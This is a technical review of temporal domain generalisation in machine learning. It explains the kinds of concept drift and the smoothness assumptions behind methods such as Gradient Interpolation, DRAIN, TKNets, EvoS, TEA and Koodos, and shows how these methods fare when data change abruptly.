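# Smooth-drift assumptions in temporal domain generalisation, and what happens when data change abruptly

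## Concept drift and the problem of predicting for the future

In machine learning, temporal domain generalisation (TDG) means training a model on data from successive past periods so that it works in a future period from which no data exist yet. For instance, a bank that retrains its credit model every January will use it on the coming year's applicants, who may differ from those of any earlier year. Most TDG methods assume that the data change smoothly, learn the pattern of change from past periods and extrapolate it. The assumption is useful when trends continue, but it fails when a pandemic, a new law or a broken sensor changes the data abruptly.

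Standard learning theory assumes that past and future examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. In *Prospective Learning*, De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) call that assumption "neither testable nor believed to be true in practice". Organisations mostly deal with changing data by retraining. In *Training for the Future*, Nasery, Thakur and colleagues (2021) describe the usual cycle, in which an organisation collects labelled data, retrains its model every 48 hours or so, and deploys the new model until the next round. Even a freshly trained model therefore always makes predictions on data newer than its training set.

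### Domains and drift

A domain is the data from one period, which is assumed to come from a single distribution. This is an approximation, because data can also change within a period, as Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *FreKoo++*. If $X$ is the input and $Y$ is the label the model should predict, the joint distribution $P_t(X,Y)$ gives the probability of each combination of the two in period $t$. Concept drift is a change in this distribution over time, so that $P_{t+1}(X,Y) \neq P_t(X,Y)$. Random variation between samples is not concept drift, because the underlying distribution stays the same.

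The joint distribution splits in two ways, $P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$ and $P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$, and drift can enter through several of these parts:

- The inputs $P(X)$ change when a bank starts to attract younger applicants, even if a person of given age and income is as likely to repay as before.
- The label frequencies $P(Y)$ change when winter comes and a larger share of a doctor's patients have flu.
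- The label rule $P(Y \mid X)$ changes when an income that once marked a safe borrower no longer does. Bai, Ling and Zhao (2022), in *Temporal Domain Generalization with Drift-Aware Dynamic Neural Networks*, use loan default as their example of this kind.

The parts are not independent. By Bayes' rule, $P(Y \mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)/P(X)$, so if flu becomes more common while its symptoms stay the same, a given cough is more likely to mean flu, and the label rule has changed too. For this reason, Žliobaitė (2010), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, sees little practical value in separating "real" drift in the label rule from "virtual" drift in the inputs. The distinction does matter for deciding when to retrain. According to *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026), drift in the label rule typically requires retraining, while drift in the inputs is only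 correlated with that need. *Drift Happens* (2026) reserves the term "concept drift" for drift in the label rule, and adds that the different kinds of drift rarely occur in isolation.

### The shapes of drift

Drift also varies in how it unfolds over time. In sudden (or abrupt) drift, the distribution changes from $P_A$ to $P_B$ at a single moment. Žliobaitė's example is Kate, a news reader who suddenly becomes interested in New Zealand meat prices because she has to write an article about them. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) lists the COVID-19 pandemic, new market regulations and equipment failure as examples.

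In gradual replacement, the old distribution $P_A$ and the new distribution $P_B$ are both active for a while. The data follow the mixture $(1-s(t))P_A + s(t)P_B$, where the weight $s(t)$ rises from 0 to 1. For example, a news reader who grows more interested in buying a flat reads more and more property news but still reads about the old topics. Early in the transition, the few examples from the new distribution are easy to mistake for noise.

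In incremental drift, a single process changes a little at each step, rather than being replaced by another. In the simplest case the change is linear, $\theta(t) = \theta_0 + v(t-t_0)$, where $\theta$ denotes the parameters of the process and $v$ the speed of change (*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, 2026). An example of incremental drift is fraudsters moving little by little from stolen credit cards to virtual cards and bots. Many authors use "gradual" for both incremental drift and gradual replacement, but halfway through incremental drift the data look like something between old and new, rather than the mixture of the two that replacement produces.

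In recurring drift, an earlier distribution returns. Public transport use alternates between weekday and weekend patterns, and *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) gives the seasons as its example. Žliobaitė does not count seasonality as drift if its timing is known for certain, but does count the summer peak in ice cream sales, because its start depends on the weather.

Whether drift appears incremental or abrupt depends on how often the data are observed. A three-month transition is incremental in weekly data but abrupt in yearly data. Abrupt drift is therefore best defined relative to the dataset, as a change between consecutive observations that is large compared with the usual change.

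### What data each problem setting allows

Several research fields deal with changing data, and they differ mainly in what information they allow the learning algorithm.

| Setting | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary domain generalisation | Labelled domains in no particular order | Nothing |
| TDG | Labelled past domains in time order, usually evenly spaced | Nothing |
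| Continuous TDG (CTDG) | Labelled past domains at arbitrary times | Nothing |
| Domain adaptation | Labelled source domains and unlabelled data from the target | Nothing further |
| Test-time adaptation | A trained model | Unlabelled inputs from the new period |
| Online learning | Labelled past data, if any | The true label after each prediction |

Ordinary domain generalisation looks for a model that works on any related domain, and it does better when the target lies among the training domains than when it lies beyond them. *Evolving Domain Generalization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested several standard methods on handwritten digits, with each successive domain rotated by another 15 degrees, and accuracy dropped at the outermost angles. Telling the model which period an example comes from is not enough to solve the problem. On a synthetic set of 30 domains whose centres move round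 a half-circle, adding the domain's number as an input raised the accuracy of a model trained on all past domains together from 72.7% to at most 74.6%. A method that learned the change from each domain to the next reached 94.2%.

TDG uses the past domains $D_1, \dots, D_T$ to produce a model for the next domain, $D_{T+1}$. Each domain may contain entirely different people or objects, whereas time-series forecasting follows the same quantity over time. Bai and colleagues treat the model weights that suit each past domain as a sequence $\omega_1, \dots, \omega_T$, known as the parameter trajectory, and predict the next weights, $\omega_{T+1}$.

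*Continuous Temporal Domain Generalization* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2024) introduced the problem of CTDG, in which records accumulate irregularly instead of at evenly spaced times. Examples include tweets gathered around political events and medical notes written only during episodes of care. The method must supply model weights $\theta(s)$ for any later time $s$ that a user requests.

Data collected after deployment make the problem easier. In online learning, the algorithm learns the true label after each prediction and can update before the next. Žliobaitė distinguishes three assumptions a designer can make about the next example: that it comes from the same source as the latest ones, that its source can be inferred from the unlabelled example itself, or that the change follows a predictable rule. The first is the most common in research on concept drift, though researchers seldom state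 it. Test-time adaptation relies on the second and TDG on the third. Yu and colleagues likewise contrast work on concept drift, which has treated change as unpredictable and reacted once it is detectable, with TDG, which aims to act in advance.

### Four meanings of "smooth"

An algorithm that gets no data from the future needs an assumption linking the future to the past. In TDG papers this assumption is usually called smoothness, but the word covers at least four different conditions.

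The simplest smoothness assumption limits the size of each step. *Generalizing to Evolving Domains with Latent Structure-Aware Sequential Autoencoder* (2022) requires the distance between consecutive domains to be at most $\epsilon$. Learning theory uses a similar condition, and *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) gives the resulting trade-off. If the distribution moves by at most $\Delta$ per step and the algorithm trains on the latest $r$ examples, its statistical error is of order $\sqrt{\nu/r}$, where $\nu$ measures how flexible the class of models is, and its error from drift is of order $r\Delta$. Balancing the two gives a window of order $(\nu/\Delta^2)^{1/3}$ and a total error of order $(\nu\Delta)^{1/3}$. Small steps therefore keep recent data useful, but a limit on their size doesn't determine the direction of the next one.

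Whether a step is small also depends on the measure of distance. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2020) reports an experiment with 20 intermediate domains of digit images. At each step, images rotated by 55 to 60 degrees replaced another twentieth of the nearly upright ones. Consecutive domains were close in total variation, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same events, but far apart in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the data must move to turn one distribution into the other. A model that adapted domain by domain, retraining on its own predicted labels, scored 33.5% on the final domain, hardly better than a model that adapted to it directly, which scored 33.0%.

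Continuity is a different condition, which requires the change over an interval to shrink to zero as the interval does. Cai and colleagues define CTDG for label rules that change "smoothly and seamlessly over continuous time like streams without abrupt jumps". Continuity alone does little to limit how much domains a month apart can differ, because a continuous path can change a lot in a month. A continuous path can also be drawn through any finite set of observations.

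For one of their theorems, Cai and colleagues also assume that the distribution has a derivative in time and that this derivative changes slowly. If it changes by at most $L$ per unit of time, a straight-line forecast over a horizon $h$ is wrong by at most $Lh^2/2$, provided the forecaster knows the present distribution and its rate of change exactly. This is the first of the conditions to justify extending a trend. Nasery and colleagues build a similar preference into their model by penalising curvature in its output over time. They also assume that drift is "not too high", and aim to predict only the near future.

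The fourth meaning is a fixed rule of change, which does not require small steps. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one expects a number near 400 after 100, 202 and 301, but has no basis for predicting what follows −20, 1300 and 4. Formally, they look for one mapping $g$ that turns each domain into an approximation of the next, and call the environment $\lambda$-consistent if the error of the best such mapping differs by at most $\lambda$ between any two domains. Their bound on the future error contains both $\lambda$ and the mapping's error on past domains, since a mapping can be consistently bad. They argue that learning depends on how stable the pattern of change is, so even fast change is learnable if its pattern is stable. *Generalizing across Temporal Domains with Koopman Operators* (2024) takes the same position. However, $\lambda$ also covers the future domain, so past data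 cannot establish that it is small.

### Abrupt change can be predictable

If a shop's customers change every Monday, when commuters replace weekend visitors, the drift is abrupt but predictable from the calendar. Sunday's data alone would not be enough to predict it, because they do not show whether the next day is another weekend day or a working day.

De Silva and colleagues analyse a simple case of such switching, in which a label equals 1 with probability 0.2 at odd times and 0.8 at even times. Any predictor that ignores time does no better than chance, because the two probabilities average to 0.5. A predictor that alternates between two predictions can reach 20% error, the lowest possible. Variants with no built-in information about how the two distributions relate, or about the switch at every step, also reached 20% error but needed more data.

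In a slow random walk, each step is small and has no preferred direction, so the best forecast of any later position is the current one, and the typical error grows with the square root of the forecast horizon. Extending the last step doubles the expected squared error of the next forecast, because it adds the noise of the previous step to that of the coming one. Under this kind of drift, a model fitted to the most recent domain and left unchanged is hard to beat. *Learning under random distributional shifts* (2023) models change between periods in a related way, as random shifts in the probabilities of events. More generally, *Black-Mamba* (2026) splits drift into a predictable part and an "innovation", the part that cannot be inferred from past data.

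A process can also become harder to predict further into the future. In another example from De Silva and colleagues, a two-state process stays in its current state with probability 0.1 at each step and otherwise switches. The best guess is right 90% of the time one step ahead, 82% two steps ahead and about 55% ten steps ahead, which is close to chance.

### The rotating crescents

A standard test case in TDG, the "two moons", consists of two interlocking crescents of points in the plane, one for each class. The figure rotates counter-clockwise by 18 degrees per time unit. The inputs and the label rule rotate together, so a location that belongs to one class now may belong to the other later. The classes stay equally frequent. The drift is smooth in all four senses because the rotation speed is constant.

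Bai and colleagues use ten domains at 18-degree intervals, training on the first nine and testing on the last. A boundary fitted to the ninth domain is therefore 18 degrees off for the test domain. Cai and colleagues draw 50 random times between 0 and 50 and test on the last 30% of the domains. The final test domains lie about 15 time units, or three quarters of a turn, beyond the training data. But a full turn takes 20 units, so the crescents have already passed through every test orientation during training.

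Real data may not change so steadily, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix on the limitations of Koodos, their method for extending a model's weights through continuous time. They write that both TDG and CTDG assume that drift follows "certain predictable, smooth patterns". Predictability and smoothness are separate properties, as the Monday switch and the random walk show. Cai and colleagues say that other kinds of drift may need alternative frameworks, and they suggest combining frameworks to cover the full range.

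## How discrete-time methods learn a step from one period to the next

Methods for equally spaced periods learn how something changes from one period to the next, then apply that change once more to predict the future. Depending on the method, what changes is the network's output, its weights, hidden variables, features, or the proportions in which it mixes past models. The assumption about drift therefore enters each method at a different place. Some methods include it as a term in the training loss, while others make it only by using the same transition at every step.

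### Extending the output along its tangent

Gradient Interpolation (GI), the method of Nasery and colleagues, adds time as an input to an ordinary neural network. The resulting network $F_\theta(x,t)$ returns a score for each possible label of an example $x$ at time $t$. It receives linear and sine functions of $t$, so it can represent both trends and cycles. Its activation functions, which determine how each unit responds to its input, also have thresholds and slopes that vary with time.

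Because the training data cover only a few moments, a flexible network can fit each moment separately and behave arbitrarily between and after them. GI limits this freedom with the loss

$$\ell\big(y; F_\theta(x,t)\big) + \lambda \max_{\delta \in (-\Delta,\Delta)} \ell\left(y; F_\theta(x,t-\delta) + \delta\,\frac{\partial F_\theta(x,t-\delta)}{\partial t}\right)$$

where $\ell$ is an ordinary prediction loss and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term measures how well the network predicts the label $y$ at time $t$. For the second, the method takes the network's output at a nearby time $t-\delta$, extends it along its tangent to $t$, and compares the result with the same label. An inner search looks for the $\delta$ within the window $\Delta$ that gives the worst result. When $\delta$ is negative, the starting point lies after $t$, so data from the last training period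 also constrain the network's output and slope at slightly later times.

The smoothness assumption comes from the second term. If the output is twice differentiable in time, the tangent differs from it by at most $\frac{\delta^2}{2}\max\left|\partial^2 F_\theta/\partial t^2\right|$. GI therefore favours outputs that are nearly linear in time over a window whose width the user chooses. A steady trend is not penalised, however steep it is, whereas a penalty on the derivative itself, $\lambda\,\|\partial F_\theta/\partial t\|^2$, would discourage any change.

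Nasery and colleagues show the difference on artificial data with two equally frequent labels. One binary feature matches the label 60% of the time at time 0, 70% at time 1 and 80% at time 2. A second feature always matches it 60% of the time. Each remaining feature matches it 99% of the time at one moment and 50% otherwise. A time-aware network without the extra term relied on these briefly predictive features, and scored 99% on the training data but 49.5% at time 3. With a strong penalty on the derivative, accuracy at time 3 was 47.4%, because the penalty flattened the useful trend as well. GI reached 70.9%. The first feature alone would have been right 90% of the time at time 3, so GI recovered only part of the trend.

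In the GI paper's experiments on standard datasets, the method first trains on all periods and then applies its special loss only to the two most recent. The slope it extends therefore mainly reflects recent data.

### Generating the next weights

Bai and colleagues object that GI varies only the activation functions over time and keeps all other parameters fixed. Their own method, DRAIN, generates new weights for each period. It starts from the probability of the next weights $\omega_{T+1}$ given all past data:

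$$\Pr(\omega_{T+1} \mid D_{1:T}) = \int \Pr(\omega_{T+1} \mid \omega_{1:T}, D_{1:T})\,\Pr(\omega_{1:T} \mid D_{1:T})\,d\omega_{1:T}$$

The second factor describes which weights suited the past periods, and the first describes which weights follow from them. If the weights in each period depend only on current and earlier data, the second factor splits into a chain with one link per period:

$$\Pr(\omega_{1:T} \mid D_{1:T}) = \prod_{s=1}^{T} \Pr(\omega_s \mid \omega_{1:s-1}, D_{1:s})$$

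DRAIN implements this chain with a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of earlier steps. At each step, an encoder compresses the previous period's weights into a short vector. The recurrent unit combines this vector with its memory, and a decoder expands the result into weights for the current period. Training adjusts all three parts so that a prediction network with these weights performs well on that period's data. After the last training period, one more step produces $\omega_{T+1}$.

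The factorisation itself does not require smooth drift, and would hold equally for weights that jumped. The restriction comes from using one recurrent unit for every step, and from a "skip connection" that mixes earlier weights into the new ones:

$$\omega_s + \lambda \sum_{i=s-\tau}^{s-1} \omega_i$$

Here $\tau$ is the number of earlier periods included. Bai and colleagues added the connection so that training on each new period would not erase what the network had learned from earlier ones. Without it, error on the rotating crescents rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. The connection also ties each new model to earlier ones, which helps less if those have suddenly become irrelevant.

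For their theorems, Bai and colleagues also assume that the next weights have a normal prior distribution centred on the present weights. Before training, the expected change is therefore zero, as in a random walk, and any direction has to come from the observed sequence. According to the theorems, DRAIN has less error and less uncertainty than either the latest model or the pooled model, which is trained on all past domains without regard to time. This advantage depends on a pattern that DRAIN can capture, which a true random walk would not provide.

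These methods also have few transitions from which to learn a pattern. A sequence of $T$ periods contains only $T-1$, so the nine training domains of the rotating crescents provide eight.

A model's weights can change abruptly even when the data change smoothly. Swapping two hidden units of a neural network, together with their connections, changes the weights but leaves every prediction the same. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) point out in *Temporal Generalization* that models trained separately on successive periods can therefore have very different weights even if they behave alike. The difference may then have little to do with drift. Starting each model from the previous one's weights keeps successive models' weights close, and in the paper's language-modelling experiments this improved both averaging and extrapolation. DRAIN avoids separate training by using one decoder to produce the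 weights for every period.

This approach scales poorly to large models, because the encoder and decoder grow with the number of weights they handle. *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied DRAIN to a small language model with an adapter, a compact set of trainable weights added to a frozen network. The adapter and its classifer had about 225,000 trainable weights. The components DRAIN uses to evolve them raised the total to 116 million.

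### Forecasting hidden variables and features

Several methods keep the weights fixed after training and forecast something smaller. One of them, LSSAE, comes from *Generalizing to Evolving Domains with Latent Structure-Aware Sequential Autoencoder*. An autoencoder compresses each input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from that code. LSSAE uses three codes. A static code $z^c$ holds what stays the same across periods, such as which digit an image shows. The code $z^w_t$ holds drift in the inputs, such as the angle of the digit, and $z^v_t$ holds drift in the labels, such as the share of each class. The two drifting codes have their own transitions:

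$$p(x_{1:T}, z^w_{1:T}, z^c) = p(z^c)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(z^w_t \mid z^w_{<t})\,p(x_t \mid z^c, z^w_t)$$

$$p(y_{1:T}, z^v_{1:T} \mid z^c) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(z^v_t \mid z^v_{<t})\,p(y_t \mid z^c, z^v_t)$$

Recurrent networks provide the transitions $p(z^w_t \mid z^w_{<t})$ and $p(z^v_t \mid z^v_{<t})$. During training, encoders infer the codes from each period's data, and the loss penalises differences between these codes and those the transitions predict. For a future period, the label transition predicts $z^v_t$, an encoder extracts $z^c$ from each new input, and a classifier combines the two. The input code $z^w_t$ is needed only during training, where it helps keep drift in the inputs out of the static code.

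Besides assuming small steps between domains, LSSAE adds an explicit smoothness constraint during training. If $q$ denotes the distribution that an encoder infers for a drifting code, then

$$\left|\,q(z_t \mid z_{<t}, \cdot) - q(z_{t-1} \mid z_{<t-1}, \cdot)\,\right| \le \alpha$$

where the dot stands for the data of the period in question. The reason for the constraint was practical, as training was unstable without it. On rotated digits, it reduced the variance of test accuracy over the last five rounds of training from 3.6 to 0.4. But it also discourages the codes from changing abruptly when the data do. The label code is categorical, so in principle it could switch from one state to another in a single step. In a test where the labels reversed from the sixth period onwards, however, LSSAE did not find the right boundary. The paper suggests that the method cannot handle an abrupt change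 in the label rule well.

Temporal Koopman Networks (TKNets), from *Generalizing across Temporal Domains with Koopman Operators*, use a linear transition instead of a recurrent one. A nonlinear system can become linear in suitable coordinates. For example, suppose $u_{t+1} = 0.9u_t$ and $v_{t+1} = 0.5v_t + u_t^2$. The second equation is nonlinear, but with $u^2$ as a third coordinate, each next value is a weighted sum of present values, because $u_{t+1}^2 = 0.81u_t^2$. The linear operator that advances a system in such coordinates is its Koopman operator. In theory it may need infinitely many coordinates, but TKNets use a neural network to learn a finite set.

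An embedding network $\phi$ first turns an input into features, measurement functions $g$ map these to the new coordinates, and a linear operator $K$ moves them one period ahead. To forecast the centre of class $k$ in period $i+1$, the method averages the transformed examples of that class from period $i$:

$$c^k_{i+1} = \frac{1}{|S^k_i|}\sum_{x \in S^k_i} K\,g(\phi(x))$$

where $S^k_i$ is the set of those examples. It then assigns each input from period $i+1$ to the class whose forecast centre lies nearest to $g(\phi(x))$. Training takes random pairs of consecutive periods and adjusts $\phi$, $g$ and $K$ to make the correct classes more probable. At deployment, examples from the last training period supply the centres for the next.

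The rule is fixed because the same operator $K$ applies to every pair of periods, however large the step between them. If the data alternated between two distributions, an operator that reversed the sign of one coordinate could map each distribution to the other. TKNets coped well with larger steps in an experiment on rotated digits. As the angle between consecutive domains grew from 3 to 20 degrees, their accuracy fell from 94.7% to 84.1%, while the pooled model's fell from 92.2% to 53.1%.

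The paper's bound on the future error shows what happens if the rule itself varies. In simplified form, it is

$$R_{T+1}(h) \le R^{K}_{T+1}(h) + \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}}\left(\sqrt{\bar d} + \sqrt{\lambda}\right)$$

Here $R_{T+1}(h)$ is the error of classifier $h$ on the real future domain, $R^{K}_{T+1}(h)$ is its error on the forecast domain, and $M$ is the range of the loss. $\bar d$ is the average mismatch between forecast and real class distributions over past transitions. As before, $\lambda$ limits how inconsistent the rule of change can be. Better training can reduce $\bar d$, but the term in $\lambda$ does not shrink as the number of past domains grows, so more history cannot compensate for a rule that changes.

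EvoS (Evolving Standardization) forecasts only the mean and spread of each feature. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023) designed it for organisations that cannot keep old data, in *Evolving Standardization for Continual Domain Generalization over Temporal Drift*. The method assumes that the features follow a normal distribution in each period, so it stores their mean $\mu^t$ and the logarithm of their standard deviation, $a^t$, and discards the examples.

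An attention module, which forms weighted combinations of the items in a sequence, takes the stored statistics and predicts the next ones. It works with windows of one, two and three periods and averages the three forecasts, since some patterns show up only over longer intervals. EvoS then standardises each feature vector $f$ with the forecast values $\hat\mu^t$ and $\hat a^t$:

$$z = \frac{f - \hat\mu^t}{\exp(\hat a^t)}$$

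If the forecast is right, the classifier receives features with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every period, so the classifier itself doesn't need to change. During training, one loss term pushes the standardised features towards these values. Another keeps the current period's features similar to artificial ones drawn from the stored distributions, so that all periods share one feature space. To predict more distant periods, EvoS adds its own forecasts to the stored statistics, so an early error can affect later forecasts.

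Xie and colleagues assume that the data change gradually according to some pattern, and that the target period is not too far away. Their design also requires the important drift to show up in the mean and spread of the features. If the labels reversed while the features stayed the same, neither the forecast statistics nor the predictions would change.

### Averaging past models

Temporal Experts Averaging (TEA) adjusts all the weights of a model but does not have to predict them individually. Liu, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging*, build the future model from one "expert" per past period:

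$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{S} \alpha_i\theta_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{S}\alpha_i = 1$$

where $\theta_i$ are the weights of the expert for period $i$ and $S$ is the number of periods. The method first trains a base model on all periods together. It then fine-tunes this model on one period at a time, from the most recent back to the earliest, with a penalty on large changes to the weights. The experts must differ enough to reflect their own periods, but their weights must stay close enough for an average to work.

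The next step is to decide how much each expert should count. TEA takes the differences between the experts and the base model and finds the few directions in which they vary most, using principal component analysis. Each expert then has a position in a space with only a few dimensions. ARIMA, a standard model for forecasting a series from its own past, predicts where the future model would lie along each dimension. If $d_i$ is the distance from expert $i$ to the predicted position, its share is

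$$\alpha_i = \frac{(d_{\max}-d_i)^r}{\sum_j (d_{\max}-d_j)^r}$$

The farthest expert gets no weight, and a larger $r$ concentrates the average on the nearest ones. Experts close to the future domain should have less bias, but spreading the weight over many experts cancels more of their random errors, so the weighting is a compromise between the two kinds of error.

Liu and colleagues assume smooth drift in two ways. Neighbouring periods must be similar enough for small adjustments to suffice, and the positions of the experts must follow a path that ARIMA can extend. A poor forecast does limited damage because it changes only the proportions in which the experts are mixed. To test this, they shuffled the order of the training periods. On yearbook portraits, accuracy fell from 95.95% to 95.47%, compared with 88.46% for the pooled model, so nearly all of the gain came from averaging rather than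 forecasting. On satellite images, the gain was smaller, and shuffling removed more than half of it. The proportions still matter, because reversing the order of the coefficients brought average accuracy over seven datasets below that of the pooled model.

### How far a forecast can leave the past

Madaan and colleagues separate methods whose new weights stay within the convex hull of past weights from methods whose new weights can go beyond it. The convex hull is the set of all averages of the past weights with non-negative coefficients that sum to one. TEA's weights stay inside it by construction, whereas GI and DRAIN count as extrapolation.

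A simplified version of the rotating crescents illustrates the distinction. Suppose the correct boundary is a straight line through the origin, and a weight vector of length 1 gives its direction. The vector points to 0, 18 and 36 degrees in three successive periods, so it should point to 54 degrees in the fourth.

| Forecasting rule | Predicted direction |
|---|---|
| Equal average of the three models | 18° |
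| Latest model | 36° |
| Latest model plus the last change | 52° |
| Linear operator fitted to the two changes | 54° |

No average of the three vectors can point beyond 36 degrees. Adding the last change, which is a first-order Taylor step, is nearly right for one period. But the step always has the same direction, so repeating it never turns the boundary past 117 degrees. The linear operator is a rotation by 18 degrees and stays correct as long as the rotation continues.

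A method that can leave the hull does not always forecast better. Cai, Song and colleagues trained several methods on 15 domains of the rotating crescents and tested them on the next five. TEA misclassified 17% to 26% of the points, depending on the underlying model. On the smallest model, where there was enough memory to run DRAIN too, DRAIN's error was 21.4% and TEA's was 21.8%. Real data can also lack a steady direction. Madaan and colleagues applied a Taylor step to the weights of a news summarisation model and used future data to find the best step size. It was often smaller than the last change, and sometimes it was negative, meaning that moving back towards older weights worked better than moving forward.

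Of these methods, averaging methods assume the least about the direction of drift. They require only that some mixture of past models suit the future. GI also assumes that the recent trend will continue for a short time. EvoS can forecast statistics outside their past range because its attention module applies learned linear maps as well as averages, but it requires a pattern in those statistics. TKNets assume that one linear rule fits every transition, including the next. DRAIN and LSSAE allow the widest range of rules because a recurrent network can respond nonlinearly to the whole sequence so far.

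A more restrictive rule can work better when there are few periods to learn from. LoTiC, a method proposed by Cai, Song and colleagues, allows a direct comparison of different rules. It writes the change to a model's weights as $\Delta W(t) = BF_tA$, where $A$ and $B$ stay fixed over time and only the small matrix $F_t$ evolves. On yearbook portraits, with 20 training periods, the most restrictive of three rules, which multiplies $F_t$ by the same matrix at each step, gave an error of 9.3%. A network with time as its input gave 11.5% and a recurrent network 12.9%, compared with 13.8% for an adapter that did not change over time. These results come from a single dataset.

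A recurrent network's flexibility helps with abrupt drift only if the training data contain similar jumps. Suppose a shop's customers change abruptly every fourth period. A recurrent network trained on 20 periods would see about five such changes and could learn to predict the next one on time. If the first jump comes after training, the network has no example of it, and its forecast will continue the pattern it learned.

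## How continuous-time methods extend a path

The methods in the previous section learn one step and repeat it, which works only if every step covers the same length of time. Crescents that rotate by 18 degrees per time unit turn 5.4 degrees over a gap of 0.3 units and 37.8 degrees over a gap of 2.1 units, so no single learned step can represent both. Continuous-time methods instead learn a rate of change, or a path as a function of time, from which they can calculate a model for any moment.

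In CTDG, "irregular" refers to the timing of the observations, not to the drift. For a dataset of school yearbook portraits, Cai and colleagues drew 40 years at random from the 84 between 1930 and 2013. This left uneven gaps in the record but didn't affect how steadily fashions changed. For house prices, they took 40 one-month windows at arbitrary times between 2013 and 2019. In their example of tweets gathered around political events, the observations are also irregular, while the population of users changes gradually between events. A CTDG method therefore has to handle gaps of any length, but it still assumes that the data don't change abruptly within them.

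### From a changing label rule to changing weights

Koodos, the method of Cai and colleagues, rests on a theorem about the weights of a prediction network. It assumes that the label rule $P_t(Y \mid X)$ changes continuously, and concludes that the weights $\theta_t$ of a matching network do so too. The proof first describes how the ideal predictor $g(\cdot\,;\theta_t)$ changes:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,g(\cdot\,;\theta_t) = f\big(g(\cdot\,;\theta_t),t\big)$$

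Here $f$ is the unknown law behind the drift. By the chain rule, the left side equals $J_g(\theta_t)\,\frac{d\theta_t}{dt}$, where the Jacobian $J_g$ records how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the Jacobian has an inverse, the weights follow a differential equation of their own:

$$\frac{d\theta_t}{dt} = J_g(\theta_t)^{-1} f\big(g(\cdot\,;\theta_t),t\big)$$

The theorem assumes that the label rule is continuous, but its proof uses a time derivative, so the rule must also be differentiable. If the rule jumps, the derivative does not exist and the theorem does not apply.

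Requiring the Jacobian to have an inverse is a stronger assumption. Suppose a model's output is $\theta^2$ and should equal $t$. The output changes at a constant rate, but the weight $\theta = \sqrt{t}$ starts with infinite speed at $t=0$, where the Jacobian $2\theta$ is zero. Large networks usually have no invertible Jacobian. For example, ReLU units pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero, so doubling the weights into a hidden unit and halving those out of it leaves every prediction the same. The outputs therefore cannot determine how the weights move.

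A follow-up paper by Cai, Yao and colleagues (2025), *Continuous Domain Generalization*, replaces the inverse with a pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest weight change when several would produce the required change in output. However, the pseudoinverse can jump when the number of independent directions in the Jacobian changes. The theorems make a smooth path of weights plausible, but they do not guarantee that separately trained networks will lie on one. Koodos avoids separate training by fitting the networks and their path together.

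### Koodos: a linear law in learned coordinates

The most direct approach is to train a second network to output $d\theta/dt$ and integrate the result over time. But even the small network for the crescents has thousands of weights, and there are only 35 training domains from which to learn how they change. When Cai and colleagues tried to learn the dynamics directly in weight space, the error on the crescents was 37.2%, compared with 2.8% for the full method. On rotated digits and satellite images of cyclones, the direct version ran out of memory.

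Koodos therefore uses an encoder $\varphi$ to compress the weights into a short vector $z = \varphi(\theta)$, with 32 entries in the experiments. In these coordinates the law of motion is linear:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = Kz, \qquad\text{so}\qquad z(t) = e^{K(t-t_j)}\,z(t_j)$$

The matrix $K$ approximates a Koopman operator, as in TKNets, but it describes a rate of change rather than a step. The formula takes the time gap $t-t_j$ as an input, so the same $K$ works for a gap of any length. A decoder $\varphi^{-1}$ turns the result back into weights. For image data, all domains share the convolutional layers that extract features, and only the later layers change over time.

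Training adjusts the weights for each domain, the encoder, the decoder and $K$ together. The loss has five terms:

- $L_{intri}$ measures the prediction error of each domain's own weights.
- $L_{integ}$ measures the prediction error of weights that the method carried forward from earlier domains.
- $L_{recon}$ compares each domain's weights with the result of encoding and decoding them.
- $L_{dyna}$ compares carried-forward states with the actual ones in Koopman coordinates.
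- $L_{consis}$ makes the same comparison between the decoded weights.

The total is

$$\alpha\,(L_{intri} + L_{integ}) + \beta\,(L_{recon} + L_{consis}) + \gamma L_{dyna}$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ keep the terms at similar sizes. The carried-forward terms cover every pair of an earlier and a later domain. With 35 training domains there are 595 such pairs, compared with 34 steps between neighbours. The pairs show the method many different intervals, but they are not 595 independent pieces of evidence, since they all come from the same 35 datasets.

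Cai and colleagues removed the terms one at a time. Without $L_{integ}$, error rose to 27.4% on the crescents and from 4.6% to 42.7% on rotated digits. Making the weights agree is therefore not enough, and training must also ensure that the carried-forward weights predict well. Removing $L_{consis}$ raised the error to 30.5% on the crescents but only to 5.1% on the digits. Removing the reconstruction term had the smallest effect.

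To predict for a time $s$, Koodos starts from the observed domain nearest to $s$ and follows the linear law from there. For a future time, the nearest domain is the last training domain. If that domain is small or unusual, the resulting error affects the starting point of every forecast.

According to a second theorem, continuous-time methods approximate drift at least as well as discrete ones. In the proof, the error over an interval $\Delta t$ is of order $(\Delta t)^2$ for a differential equation and $\Delta t$ for a recurrent network. For a forecast over a horizon $h$, the orders are $h^3$ and $h$. The proof depends on the higher powers being smaller, which is true only for values below 1. On the crescents the horizon reaches about 15 time units, and $15^3$ is 3,375. The case for Koodos over long horizons therefore depends on experiments rather than on this proof.

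### Reading the future from eigenvalues

A linear law lets us work out where a forecast is heading. Along each eigenvector of $K$, the state changes in proportion to $e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda = \sigma + i\omega$ is the corresponding eigenvalue. The real part $\sigma$ determines whether this component grows ($\sigma>0$), decays ($\sigma<0$) or keeps its size ($\sigma=0$). The imaginary part $\omega$ is the speed of oscillation in radians per time unit, so one cycle takes $2\pi/|\omega|$ units. The crescents complete a turn in 20 units, so a component that follows them has $\omega \approx 0.314$.

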